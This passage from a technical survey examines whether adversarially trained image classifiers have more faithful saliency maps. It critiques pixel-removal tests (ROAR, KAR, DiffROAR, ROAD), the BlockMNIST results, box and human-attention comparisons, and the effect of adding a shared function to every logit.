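where ⊙ multiplies the two maps pixel by pixel. Where experts hardly looked, the bracket is positive and the perturbation raises the loss, so the network learns to ignore those pixels. Where they looked most, the bracket is negative and the perturbation lowers the loss. This second part goes beyond the conjugate theory, which requires positive weights, but Gong and colleagues found that it improved the match.

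The table shows how much the brightest 5% of the saliency map overlapped with the brightest 5% of the gaze map, compared with ordinary ℓ2 training.

| ε | Overlap, gaze-weighted (%) | Clean accuracy, gaze-weighted (%) | Overlap, ordinary ℓ2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.4 | 67.6 | 33.4 |
| 0.5 | 38.7 | 66.6 | 33.5 |
| 1 | 42.6 | 66.7 | 34.2 |
| 5 | 50.6 | 65.0 | 31.8 |

Ordinary ℓ2 training hardly changed the overlap with the experts' gaze, raising it by 0.8 points at most and lowering it at the largest ε. Gaze-weighted training increased the overlap and reduced accuracy by less than three points. The gaze-weighted maps concentrated on parts such as the head, whereas the original maps tended to cover the whole bird.

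Gong and colleagues say that this makes the network "think" more like a human. The maps are still exact derivatives, so the network became relatively more sensitive to small changes at the pixels the experts looked at. But this doesn't establish that the network identifies the species from the head, because it might still rely on the wings or the background when those change by a large amount. If training can move a map towards human expectations this easily, matching them is weak evidence that the map is faithful.

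## Removing pixels to test whether the map is faithful

If a saliency map is faithful, erasing the pixels it marks as important should hurt the classifier's performance more than erasing other pixels. Researchers can measure this without asking people whether the map looks right, and robust models have mostly done better than standard ones. But most of these tests train a new network on the damaged images, which makes it hard to tell whether the result reflects the original network or just the images.

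### Remove and Retrain

The simplest test is to erase the marked pixels and run the same network again. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed why this can mislead. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet to 76.68% accuracy, then replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. Accuracy fell to 0.5%, but new networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was still in the damaged images, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen images like them.

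Their test, Remove and Retrain (ROAR), therefore trains new networks at every stage:

1. Train a network and compute its saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Rank the pixels of each image by importance, and replace a fixed fraction from the top of the ranking with the average colour.
3. Train a new network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, on the altered training images.
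4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, then repeat with other fractions.

A steep fall in accuracy suggests that the map is faithful. Keep and Retrain (KAR) instead replaces the least important pixels, so accuracy should stay high if the map is good.

Because photographs are so redundant, the raw accuracies mean little on their own. The baseline is a random ranking, which erases the same number of pixels regardless of what they show. The accuracies in this table are invented to illustrate the comparison.

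| Pixels replaced | Random ranking (%) | Most important replaced, ROAR (%) | Least important replaced, KAR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 | 66 | 72 |
| 50% | 60 | 48 | 66 |
| 90% | 40 | 29 | 53 |

Under ROAR, the map lowers accuracy by 4, 12 and 11 points more than the random ranking does, an average of 9. Under KAR, it preserves 2, 6 and 13 points more accuracy than the random ranking, an average of 7. A map that did worse than random would get a negative score.

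Hooker and colleagues tested standard networks on ImageNet and on sets of bird and food photographs, training five new networks for each setting. The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than the random ranking at every fraction of pixels removed. They also did no better than a Sobel filter, a simple edge detector.

Part of this failure came from how the pixels were ranked. When Hooker and colleagues squared the values before ranking the pixels, the same three methods did slightly better than random. Squaring can change a ranking only if the original ranking used signs, so it must have put pixels with large negative derivatives at the bottom, even though the network is as sensitive to them as to pixels with large positive ones.

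KAR separated the methods much less well than ROAR did, with accuracies in a narrow range, probably because a network can learn a lot from almost any large sample of pixels.

### Scores that rise with the training budget

Kim and colleagues used both tests to compare robust and standard models. They trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and varied the ℓ2 budget from 0 to 1.6 in steps of 0.08. They also varied the ℓ∞ budget in steps of 0.002. (The printed upper limit for ℓ∞ is 0.4, probably a misprint for 0.04, which would give the same number of steps.)

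For each map, they replaced 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the pixels with a constant, trained three new networks at each fraction, and averaged the networks' accuracies. The map's score was the area between its accuracy curve and the random ranking's curve, which corresponds to the average gap in the invented example.

Scores generally rose with the strength of the training attack for both the loss gradient and gradient × input, except for the plain gradient of ℓ2-trained networks under KAR. ℓ∞-trained networks scored much higher than ℓ2-trained ones under KAR, but slightly lower under ROAR. Kim and colleagues infer that the gradients of ℓ2-trained networks are better at identifying important pixels, and those of ℓ∞-trained networks at identifying unimportant ones. This fits the linear theory, in which ℓ∞ training removes weak features from the gradient and ℓ2 training leaves them with small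 weights.

Gradient × input scored higher than the plain gradient. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the large change made by erasing a pixel. Gradient × input estimates the effect of a pixel's whole value, while the plain gradient estimates the effect of a tiny change to it.

The test also favours gradient × input for a reason unrelated to the network. Kim and colleagues use pixel values from −1 to 1, so zero is mid-grey, and gradient × input assigns no importance to mid-grey pixels. If the constant used for erasing is also close to grey, erasing those pixels barely changes the image. The method would then correctly rank these pixels as unimportant even if the gradient were meaningless.

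Kim and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes the gradient better reflect the network's internal representation. Their strict criterion required the worst adversarially trained network to score higher than the best standard one. A rising trend doesn't show that the networks met this criterion, although it makes chance an unlikely explanation for the higher scores.

Across the trained networks, interpretability scores rose almost steadily as accuracy on clean images fell, again except for the plain gradient of ℓ2-trained networks under KAR. Kim and colleagues call this a trade-off and suggest reducing it by combining adversarial training with attribution methods that, like gradient × input, estimate a pixel's whole effect, or by finding better ways to apply ℓ∞ training.

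However, a larger training budget both lowers accuracy and raises the scores, so the two would move in opposite directions even if neither affected the other. An underfitted standard network, like the control Zhang and Zhu used, could have shown whether lower accuracy alone raises the scores.

### Comparing the top of the ranking with the bottom

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, combined the two tests into one score, DiffROAR. They keep the top k% of the pixels in every image, set the rest to zero, and train a new network. They do the same with the bottom k% and subtract:

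$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \mathrm{Acc}(\text{top } k\% \text{ kept}) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{bottom } k\% \text{ kept})$$

In the invented example, keeping the top 10% of pixels gives 53% accuracy (KAR at 90% replaced), and keeping the bottom 10% gives 29% (ROAR at 90% replaced). DiffROAR is the difference, 24 points, which is also the sum of the map's two advantages over the random ranking (11 and 13). A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means that the pixels with the largest gradients are less useful for classification than those with the smallest.

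Shah and colleagues ranked the entries of the logit gradient by absolute value, treated each colour value separately, and averaged over five runs. They studied four datasets:

| Dataset | Network | DiffROAR of the standard network |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Fully connected, two hidden layers | Positive |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fully connected, two hidden layers | About the same as random for most k |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Negative when k is below about 40% |
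| ImageNet-10 (80,000 photographs in ten broad classes) | ResNet-18 | Negative when k is below about 40% |

The adversarially trained networks did much better than the standard network, by roughly 10 to 30 points on SVHN when 10% of the pixels remained. With an ℓ∞ training budget of 2/255, keeping the top 5% of pixels gave about 40 points more accuracy than keeping the bottom 5%. Larger budgets raised the score on all four datasets, for both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training.

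The difference also appeared in other convolutional networks. With 20% of the pixels kept, standard versions of DenseNet-121, Inception v3 and VGG-11 scored about −5, 2 and 1 points. Training with an ℓ∞ budget of 6/255 raised all three to about 15.

Shah and colleagues varied many details of the test without changing this pattern. They used loss gradients instead of logit gradients, filled the erased pixels with random noise instead of zeros, and changed the settings for training the new networks. Ranking pixels by signed gradients improved the standard ResNet-18's score when fewer than half the pixels remained, but the robust networks still did better.

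The negative scores are the most surprising result, because a noisy map should score near zero. A negative score means that the standard networks' largest gradients tended to fall on less informative pixels. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that a standard transformer's gradient was largest in the flat parts of the image. If the ResNets behaved the same way, their top pixels would have come largely from areas of plain sky or wall, which contain little information about the class, and this would explain the negative scores. However, a network can still be highly sensitive to small changes in such areas.

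### What a new network can't show

ROAR, KAR and DiffROAR all measure the accuracy of new networks and use the original network only to rank the pixels. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on a different attribution method, notes that ROAR therefore indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset, more than those of a particular model.

On an artificial dataset made by Hooker and colleagues, removing features gave very different results with and without retraining. Each example had 16 features. Only four carried information about the label, but all 16 contained the same random noise, in different proportions. The researchers removed the 12 uninformative features first, which they treated as the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, the accuracy of their linear model fell quickly. With retraining, it held steady until they began removing the informative features. They took this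 as evidence that retraining gives the right answer.

But the original model used the uninformative features to cancel the disturbance. A smaller example makes this easier to see. Suppose that the label y is 1 or −1, that η is a large random disturbance, and that there are three features:

$$x_1 = 2y+\eta, \qquad x_2 = y+\eta, \qquad x_3 = \eta$$

A classifier that computes x₁ − x₃ gets 2y and is always right. It depends completely on x₃, even though x₃ alone contains no information about the label. Setting x₃ to zero leaves the classifier with 2y + η, so its accuracy is close to chance when η is large. A classifier retrained without x₃ can compute x₁ − x₂ instead and is again always right. ROAR therefore rates x₃ as unimportant, which is correct for the data but wrong for the original classifier.

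In the problem with strong and weak features, ROAR and KAR would score the robust model's map very differently. The robust classifier, which was right 95% of the time, used only the strong feature, so its gradient was a perfectly faithful map. If we remove the strong feature and train a new classifier in the standard way, it can reach 99.9% accuracy by averaging the 900 weak features. The map would get no credit under ROAR, because accuracy hardly falls when its top feature is removed. It would get a lot of credit under KAR, because the strong feature alone gives 95% accuracy and a typical weak one only 54%.

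Hooker and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original model too. If it doesn't fall, either the model did not use those pixels or other pixels carry the same information. Removing different fractions of the pixels should then reveal the redundancy, because accuracy will drop sharply once the last copy is gone. This helps when a few features duplicate each other exactly, but the 900 weak features would disappear gradually, so accuracy would not drop sharply.

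Shah and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation. Their test assumes that the new networks learn the same features as the original, and they cite several studies in which networks with the same architecture learned similar features in separate training runs. This reply is reasonable for standard networks but weaker for robust ones, because DiffROAR measures the new networks' ordinary accuracy, so nothing keeps them from using the fragile features that adversarial training suppresses. Training the new networks adversarially would give a closer match but take much more computation.

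This mismatch can lower a robust classifier's ROAR score, as it does in the example with the strong feature. The high scores of robust networks are still good evidence that their gradients highlight informative pixels, but concluding that the networks rely on those pixels requires a further assumption. Shah and colleagues therefore also built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew the informative region in advance.

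### The shape of the hole

Erased pixels also leave a visible pattern. If a map traces a bird and the test paints those pixels grey, a new network trained on the altered images can learn to recognise the bird from the shape of the grey area.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) measured this leak by estimating how much the masks alone reveal about the class. When the removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, the masks revealed almost as much as the altered images.

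When a map traces the object, the leak keeps accuracy high both after the important pixels are removed, which lowers the ROAR score, and when only those pixels remain, which raises the KAR score. Robust networks tend to have maps with recognisable outlines, so both effects could be larger for them. Shah and colleagues' check with random noise doesn't rule this out, because a patch of noise also has a visible shape.

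Blurry maps also get better scores on these tests, as *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) showed. The paper compared two ways of erasing pixels at random from CUB-200, a set of bird photographs. One erased scattered pixels and the other erased a single rectangle.

| Share of image erased | Accuracy, scattered pixels (%) | Accuracy, one rectangle (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6 | 65.9 |
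| 50% | 71.0 | 28.2 |
| 90% | 62.0 | 5.3 |

Neither ranking contains any information about a network, but the rectangle would have an excellent ROAR score because a large rectangle removes each pixel along with most of the neighbours that would otherwise show roughly what was there.

Song and colleagues then blurred real saliency maps before ranking the pixels. Blurring a map can't add information about the network, because the blur uses only the map itself (an instance of the data processing inequality). Yet Gaussian blurring improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets. Even without added blur, the smoothness of the masks accounted for 82 to 95% of the variation in accuracy among the attribution methods.

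They also give an example in which a useless map gets the better score. Two pixels are each 0 or 1 at random, and the label is the value of the first pixel. A map marks the first pixel in half of the cases and the second in the other half, depending on what the model relies on. After the marked pixel is set to 0, a new classifier can still be right 75% of the time. If the map instead marks the first pixel every time, it reveals nothing about the model, but accuracy falls to 50%, so the ROAR score improves.

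*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already found a sign of this bias on CIFAR-10. Its method did slightly worse under ROAR than two methods with smoother maps, and smoothing its maps closed the gap.

Song and colleagues report no results for adversarially trained networks, so the size of the effect on robust models is unknown. However, Kim and colleagues observed that ℓ2-trained networks had smooth gradients, while ℓ∞-trained networks had sparse, broken-up ones. The slight ROAR advantage of ℓ2 training could therefore come from smoothness alone.

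DiffROAR should be less vulnerable to this bias. If a ranking is smooth but unrelated to the image, the top and bottom pixels form equally smooth patches, so on average they should be equally informative and the score should be near zero. Smoothness alone therefore can't easily explain the positive DiffROAR scores of robust networks.

Edges are a more serious alternative explanation. Kim and colleagues compared their maps only with a random ranking. Shah and colleagues used random rankings and linear models, whose maps are the same for every image. Neither study reports an edge detector as a baseline, even though Hooker and colleagues had found that the gradients of standard networks did no better than one. Outlines are informative about the class, and the gradients of robust networks tend to follow them. A Sobel filter applied to the same images might therefore score as well as a robust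 network's gradient. If it did, the high scores would show that edges are useful for classification, whether or not the network relies on them.

### Removal without retraining

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* also proposes a test, Remove and Debias (ROAD), that addresses the leak without training new networks. ROAD fills each erased pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, rather than a fixed colour. This procedure is called noisy linear imputation. The filled areas blend into the image, so the shape of the mask is harder to see and the image is closer to the intact photographs the network was trained on. The original network can then classify the altered images.

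This tests faithfulness more directly, because the fall in accuracy is now measured on the network that produced the map. In the example with three features, such a test would show that the classifier depends on x₃.

Bhusal and colleagues applied ROAD to standard and adversarially trained networks. They removed the most important pixels in steps and summarised the damage by

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\left(f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\right)$$

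where x⁽⁰⁾ is the intact image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k steps, L is the number of steps and f is the model's output. With three steps and falls of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, the score is 0.8/4 = 0.2. Higher is better. The networks and test images are the same as in their stability comparison.

| Dataset and map | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, gradient | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
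| Fashion-MNIST, integrated gradients | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, integrated gradients | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| ImageNette, gradient | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| ImageNette, integrated gradients | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Bhusal and colleagues say that adversarially trained networks typically score higher. These networks scored higher in three of the six comparisons, tied in one, and scored 0.01 lower in the other two. For the plain gradient, the map that most claims about robust models are about, the only improvement was 0.03 on CIFAR-10. The choice of method mattered more, with a switch from the gradient to integrated gradients raising the standard CIFAR-10 network's score by 0.22. As with gradient × input, some of that gain may come from multiplying by the pixel values.

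These small differences are hard to interpret because the networks may differ in how well they tolerate missing pixels, regardless of which ones are erased. All the networks classified the intact test images correctly, so they started from the same accuracy. But a network that fails easily on damaged images will get a high score with any map, and the reported scores don't subtract the accuracy lost when pixels are erased in random order.

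Suppose erasing random pixels scored 0.10 on the standard CIFAR-10 network and 0.20 on the adversarially trained one (both numbers are invented). The real gradient scores are 0.20 and 0.23, so the standard network's map would beat random erasure by 0.10 and the robust network's map by only 0.03. If the invented numbers were swapped, the robust network's map would beat random erasure by 0.13 and the standard network's map would only match it.

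The bias may disadvantage robust networks. Filling a pixel from its neighbours mainly destroys fine detail, and losing fine detail hurt Zhang and Zhu's standard network far more than their ℓ∞-trained one. A standard network might therefore lose accuracy under ROAD even when the map picks the wrong pixels, which would raise its score. Testing each network with a random ranking of the pixels would settle this without further training.

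ROAD also favors blur. In Song and colleagues' experiments, Gaussian blurring improved the ROAD result in 78 of 81 comparisons, slightly more often than it improved the ROAR result. This makes the smoothed ImageNette network's rise from 0.13 to 0.19 less convincing, because a network that smooths its internal features may also have a smoother gradient.

Shah and colleagues also ran DiffROAR without retraining. As before, standard ResNets had negative scores and robust ResNets had positive ones. But the standard and robust fully connected networks both had positive scores. Shah and colleagues attribute this inconsistency to the unusual masked images, especially when few pixels remain, and prefer the retrained version for this reason. Their explanation is plausible, because they filled the masked pixels with zeros instead of using ROAD's less conspicuous filling. Another possibility is that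 the standard fully connected networks did rely on the pixels with the largest gradients, and the retrained networks learned to use others.

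## Tests on images where the relevant region is known

If researchers know which part of an image matters, they can check whether the saliency map is bright there, without removing pixels or retraining the model. They can have people mark the region, for instance by drawing a box around a bird, or they can build the images so that only one region predicts the label.

A box drawn by a person can only test whether a map is plausible. If a network recognises ducks by the water around them, a faithful map would be bright on the water, outside the box, and would score badly. A planted region comes closer to testing whether a map is faithful, because a network can't be accurate without using the only informative region. But the network may also respond to the rest of the image. In the three-feature example, the classifier needed x₃ to cancel a disturbance, although x₃ alone contained no information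 about the label.

### A digit and a decoy

Shah and colleagues built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which the relevant region of each image is known. Each image consists of two blocks of 28 × 28 pixels, stacked in random order. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The null block contains a square patch of horizontal, vertical and slanted lines, regardless of the class. The design imitates photographs, in which the object can appear anywhere and the background also has edges.

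They trained standard and robust versions of a ResNet-18 and a fully connected network, using an ℓ2 budget of 2 for the robust ResNet-18 and 4 for the robust fully connected network. All four networks reached 99.99% accuracy on test images. Setting the whole null block to zero changed almost none of their predictions.

The maps show the gradient of the predicted class's logit. The gradient was large in both blocks for the standard networks, but for the robust networks it was large on the digit and small in the null block. Shah and colleagues also measured the share of the highest-ranked pixels that fell in the null block, averaged over the test images, and it was much larger for the standard networks. They found the same contrast with the digits 2 and 4, with 3 and 7 (using an ℓ∞ adversary), and with all ten digits.

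This is the best evidence so far that robust gradients do more than trace edges. An edge detector would outline the lines in the null block as readily as the digit, so these tests hardly need the comparison between robust networks' maps and a Sobel filter that the pixel-removal studies lacked.

The null block is easy to ignore, though, because its pattern is always the same, while the backgrounds of photographs vary. A harder test would tile photographs of several classes into a grid and measure how much of the saliency map for one class falls on that class's photograph. Comparing robust and standard networks on such grids would show whether the result extends beyond digits.

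### Feature leakage

Shah and colleagues suggest that a standard network's gradient marks the places where informative features appear in other images as well as in the current one, an effect they call feature leakage. A digit can be in either half of a BlockMNIST image, so both halves of the saliency map are bright.

To test the idea, they fixed the digit at the top of every image and trained standard networks again. The gradients now highlighted the digit and left the null block dark. The null block still had the same lines, so its edges can't have made it bright before. The difference was that digits no longer appeared in the lower half.

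They also considered whether the poor gradients of standard networks were left over from the random initial weights. On their four ordinary image datasets, the gradients after training were at least ten times as large as those before it, and the two were uncorrelated, so training must have produced the poor gradients.

Leakage also occurs with methods other than the plain gradient. In standard networks, both blocks were also bright with SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation (which passes a relevance score backwards through the layers). In the robust networks, these methods marked only the digit, except for layer-wise relevance propagation on the ResNet-18.

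The occlusion result affects how to interpret leakage because occlusion doesn't use derivatives. It covers a small patch and records how much the network's output changes. If covering part of the null block changes the output, the network does respond to that block, even though blanking it out rarely changes the predicted class. The standard network's gradient then correctly describes its sensitivity, but is a poor guide to which part of the image identified the digit. On this reading, adversarial training improved the map by changing what the network responds to.

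### A theorem for a simpler dataset

To analyse leakage mathematically, Shah and colleagues replaced the images with rows of d blocks:

$$x = [\,\eta g_1,\;\dots,\;y u+\eta g_j,\;\dots,\;\eta g_d\,]$$

The label y is 1 or −1, u is a fixed unit vector, the g's are random noise and η is the noise level. The signal yu appears in a single block j, chosen at random from the first half of the row, so the second half never contains a signal. In the simplest case, there are ten blocks of one number each and no noise. An example with label 1 might then be (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0).

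The theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, in the limit of infinite width. Chizat and Bach had already shown that if gradient descent converges for such a network, it converges to a max-margin classifier, which makes the score of its least certain training example as large as possible for weights of a fixed total size. Shah and colleagues proved that, if η is less than 1/(10d), there is a max-margin classifier whose loss gradient has the same non-zero length on every block in the first half, regardless of which block contains the signal, and is zero on the second half.

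The classifier in their proof makes the reason clear. In the simplest case, up to a constant factor, its score is

$$f(x)=\tfrac12\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(1+s)-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-s)\big], \qquad s=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5$$

which equals s whenever s lies between −1 and 1. A sum treats all five positions alike, so its gradient can't show which one holds the signal. The classifier has no need to know, because the other four positions are always zero. The gradient is right about this classifier, since changing any of the five numbers would change its score.

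The theorem proves only that such a max-margin classifier exists, so training could find a different one. In an experiment with 10,000 hidden neurons, however, the standard network's gradient was equally large at all five positions, consistent with the theorem. When the same network was trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.35, its gradient was large only at the position with the signal.

Shah and colleagues have no corresponding theorem for adversarial training. They conjecture that it leads to a classifier which, again up to a constant factor, computes

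$$f_{\mathrm{rob}}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_i-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-3x_i-1)\big]$$

In this classifier, a position affects the output only if its value is above 1/3 or below −1/3. At an empty position, both ReLUs output zero, so the gradient is zero. They prove that this classifier's gradient is non-zero only at the signal, but they don't prove that adversarial training finds this classifier.

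The table shows what the two classifiers do when an attacker lowers each of the five values by 0.35. The correct label is 1, so a positive score is correct.

| First five values | Score of the sum classifier | Score of the threshold classifier |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| (−0.35, −0.35, 0.65, −0.35, −0.35) | −0.75 | 0.75 |

The attack on the sum classifier succeeds mostly because of the four empty positions, which together contribute −1.4. To resist it, a network has to ignore small values where it detects no signal, so its gradient there becomes zero. This could explain why the null block is dark in the robust BlockMNIST maps.

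The constants in the conjecture can't be right as printed. Shah and colleagues state it for budgets close to 0.5, but the threshold classifier already fails at a budget of 0.45, because the four empty positions outweigh the signal. Changing the threshold from 1/3 to 0.45 would fix this. Any threshold between 0 and 1 gives the same pattern in the gradient, so the error doesn't affect the explanation of the saliency map.

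### Boxes drawn around objects

No one knows for certain which region of a real photograph a network uses, so researchers have compared maps with boxes drawn by people. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) makes this comparison for a standard ResNet-50 and one trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3. It uses 1,500 correctly classified ImageNet photographs in which the box covered less than 80% of the picture. The table shows the share of each map's total attribution that fell inside the box.

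| Map | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Gradient × input | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Boundary-based integrated gradients | 0.54 | 0.74 |

The last row shows the method that Wang and colleagues propose, which replaces the black baseline of integrated gradients with the nearest adversarial example they can find. Even this method put less of its attribution inside the box on the standard network than the plain gradient did on the robust network.

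The robust network did better in every row, but the table lacks a baseline. A uniformly bright map would score the average share of the image that the boxes cover. If that share were about half, the standard network's gradient would be no better than a uniform map.

The robust network's gradient was better than the standard network's only in the location of its large entries. Inside the box, 50% of its entries were positive, the same as for the standard network, so brightening a pixel on the object was as likely to lower the class's logit as to raise it. Etmann and colleagues' signed alignments on ImageNet, which had a median near zero, are consistent with this. A viewer therefore can't use the signs of the robust gradient to separate evidence for the class from evidence against it.

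Wang and colleagues explain the improvement by how close the gradient at an image is to the gradient at the nearest point on the decision boundary. When the two are close, the map shows the change that would alter the prediction. They measured the distance between these gradients on ImageNet and got 8.48 for the standard network and 0.41 for the ℓ2-trained one. However, adversarial training makes gradients shorter, and two short vectors are close together whatever their directions, so comparing the angle between the gradients would be a fairer test.

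They also acknowledge that many of the boxes miss relevant objects or include large areas unrelated to the class.

In their bird-location test, Aggarwal and colleagues found that a small training budget worked better than larger ones. They also measured whether the network classified the species correctly.

| Training budget | Box correct (%) | Species correct (%) | Both correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
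| None | 60.4 | 81.1 | 50.0 |
| 0.5 | 77.9 | 78.7 | 61.0 |
| 1 | 74.6 | 75.9 | 55.9 |
| 2 | 69.9 | 70.0 | 50.1 |

At the largest budget, the gain in location accuracy offset the loss in classification accuracy. At the smallest, the network got both the species and the box right for 61.0% of the birds, close to the 62.3% achieved by a method designed to locate objects. Lower classification accuracy doesn't fully explain the decline at larger budgets, because the share of correct boxes also fell from 78% to 72% among birds whose species the network named correctly.

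It is unclear how far this result applies to input gradients. Most methods for this task draw the box from a class activation map, which shows where the last convolutional layer responds to the class, and Aggarwal and colleagues don't specify which map they used. Scoring by boxes also favors maps that cover the whole bird, so if a network identifies species by the beak, a faithful map might score worse.

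### Maps of human attention

A box treats every pixel of an object as equally relevant. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) used finer maps from an online game called ClickMe. Players marked the parts of an ImageNet photograph that seemed important for recognising the object, and a VGG-16 network tried to name the object from those parts alone, so players were choosing parts that would help a machine. They mostly marked the faces of animals and the working parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel.

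Fel and colleagues correlated the pixel rankings in these maps with those in the gradient maps of 84 networks. They divided the result by 0.66, the correlation between two halves of the human players, so a score of 100% would mean that a network agreed with people as well as people agreed with one another.

Thirteen of the 84 networks had been trained to resist noise or adversarial examples. Fel and colleagues don't discuss these networks' scores as a group, but none of them can have scored above 38%, the highest score of any network, which came from a standard DenseNet-121. That score corresponds to an original correlation of about 0.25.

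Even that limit is less impressive than it sounds, because only half of the networks beat a baseline that uses neither a network nor the photograph being tested. The baseline is the average of all the human maps, which Fel and colleagues used as the prediction for every photograph because objects in ImageNet tend to be near the centre.

Training directly on the human maps worked far better. Fel and colleagues penalized differences between the network's gradient and the human map at several levels of detail. This raised a vision transformer's score from 28.7% to 72.6% and its accuracy by about 4%. Gong and colleagues' results with experts' gaze follow the same pattern.

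Training this way might improve a network's gradient without changing how it makes decisions. Fel and colleagues found some evidence for and against this. The transformer's attention maps, which trace how it passes information between patches, correlated about as well with the human maps after retraining (0.38) as before (0.39). But its behaviour changed in another experiment, in which people and networks had to detect animals in images that revealed only some of the important pixels. The retrained transformer's accuracy rose with the number of revealed pixels much as people's did, although it had no training on this task.

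### One function added to every logit

The BlockMNIST maps and Wang and colleagues' box scores both use the gradient of a single logit. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) showed in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same function of the image to every logit can change such a gradient arbitrarily without changing any prediction.

A two-pixel version of BlockMNIST illustrates this for a planted region. Let a be a pixel in the digit and b a pixel in the null block, both equal to 1. Class 1 is correct, and the logits are z₁ = a and z₂ = −a, so neither depends on b. Now add 5b to both logits.

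| | Logits | Gradient of z₁ | Gradient of z₂ | Probability of class 1 | Loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 and −1 | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 0.88 | (−0.24, 0) |
| With 5b added | 6 and 4 | (1, 5) | (−1, 5) | 0.88 | (−0.24, 0) |

Both logit maps are now brightest in the null block, although b still has no effect on the probabilities. A logit map can also hide a pixel that the classifier uses. If the logits are a + b and −a − b, the classifier uses both pixels equally. Subtracting b from each gives a and −a − 2b, so the map for class 1 shows no dependence on b. The second map shows that dependence twice as strongly as before, because the difference between the two logit gradients can't change.

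The shift can affect any map computed from one logit, including SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. Among the results on robust networks, it can affect the BlockMNIST maps, Wang and colleagues' box scores, Etmann and colleagues' main measure of alignment, and Bordt and colleagues' tangent-space measurements. It also affects Wang and colleagues' account of the decision boundary, because they use the gradient of one logit. The direction perpendicular to a boundary between two classes is the difference of their logit gradients. The shift does not affect the loss-gradient pictures or Shah and colleagues' theorem, which concerns the loss gradient of a network with a single score.

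Adversarial training doesn't rule out a large function shared by all the logits, but Shah and colleagues' DiffROAR results suggest that real networks don't have one, because loss gradients and logit gradients led to the same conclusions. They don't report this comparison for BlockMNIST.

A shared function is an unlikely explanation for the clean BlockMNIST maps of robust networks. The function would have to change with the prediction to hide a real dependence on the null block in the predicted class's map, and nothing in training encourages this. A shared function more plausibly explains some of the brightness in the standard networks' maps. If the null block raised both logits equally, the logit gradient would be large there, but blanking the block would not change any prediction, which is what Shah and colleagues observed. Subtracting one logit gradient from the other would show how much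 of the leakage remains.

Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding a tiny but very rapid wave to the loss greatly changes its gradient but hardly changes its value. Adversarial training can't rule this out either, because a wave with a height of 0.001 raises the worst-case loss by at most 0.001. But unlike a function added to every logit, the wave does change the loss slightly.

### What a logit gradient may describe instead

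Logit gradients often show recognisable objects, which is puzzling if they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that each logit also acts as a rough model of what images of its class look like. If we treat exp(z_k(x)) as proportional to the probability density of the image x within class k, the logit gradient is the direction in which the image becomes more typical of that class. Adding the same function to every logit changes the implied model of each class but not the boundaries between classes.

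To test the idea, Srinivas and Fleuret trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One method, score matching, trains the logit gradients to point towards more typical images, and another does roughly the reverse. They also used a gradient penalty, which Etmann and colleagues used to make networks robust. Score matching and the gradient penalty both gave clearer maps than standard training, and the reversed method gave the noisiest. Srinivas and Fleuret conjecture that adversarial training works in a similar way, but they didn't test adversarially trained networks.

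They then removed the pixels that each map ranked as least important and measured accuracy without retraining. Accuracy stayed higher with the clearer maps, but this may have been because the networks that produced them were more robust to missing pixels. To rule this out, they used the maps from all four networks to remove pixels, but measured accuracy only on the standard network. Its accuracy stayed higher with the maps from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks than with its own gradient.

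A map borrowed from another network can describe how the standard network works only where the two happen to agree. It may have succeeded because it shows where the object is, which helps predict the pixels that matter to any competent classifier. A robust network's clear gradient could do well in pixel-removal tests for the same reason. Srinivas and Fleuret's swap would be a simple control, since a map faithful to a robust network should predict the effect of removing pixels from that network better than a map borrowed from another robust network does.
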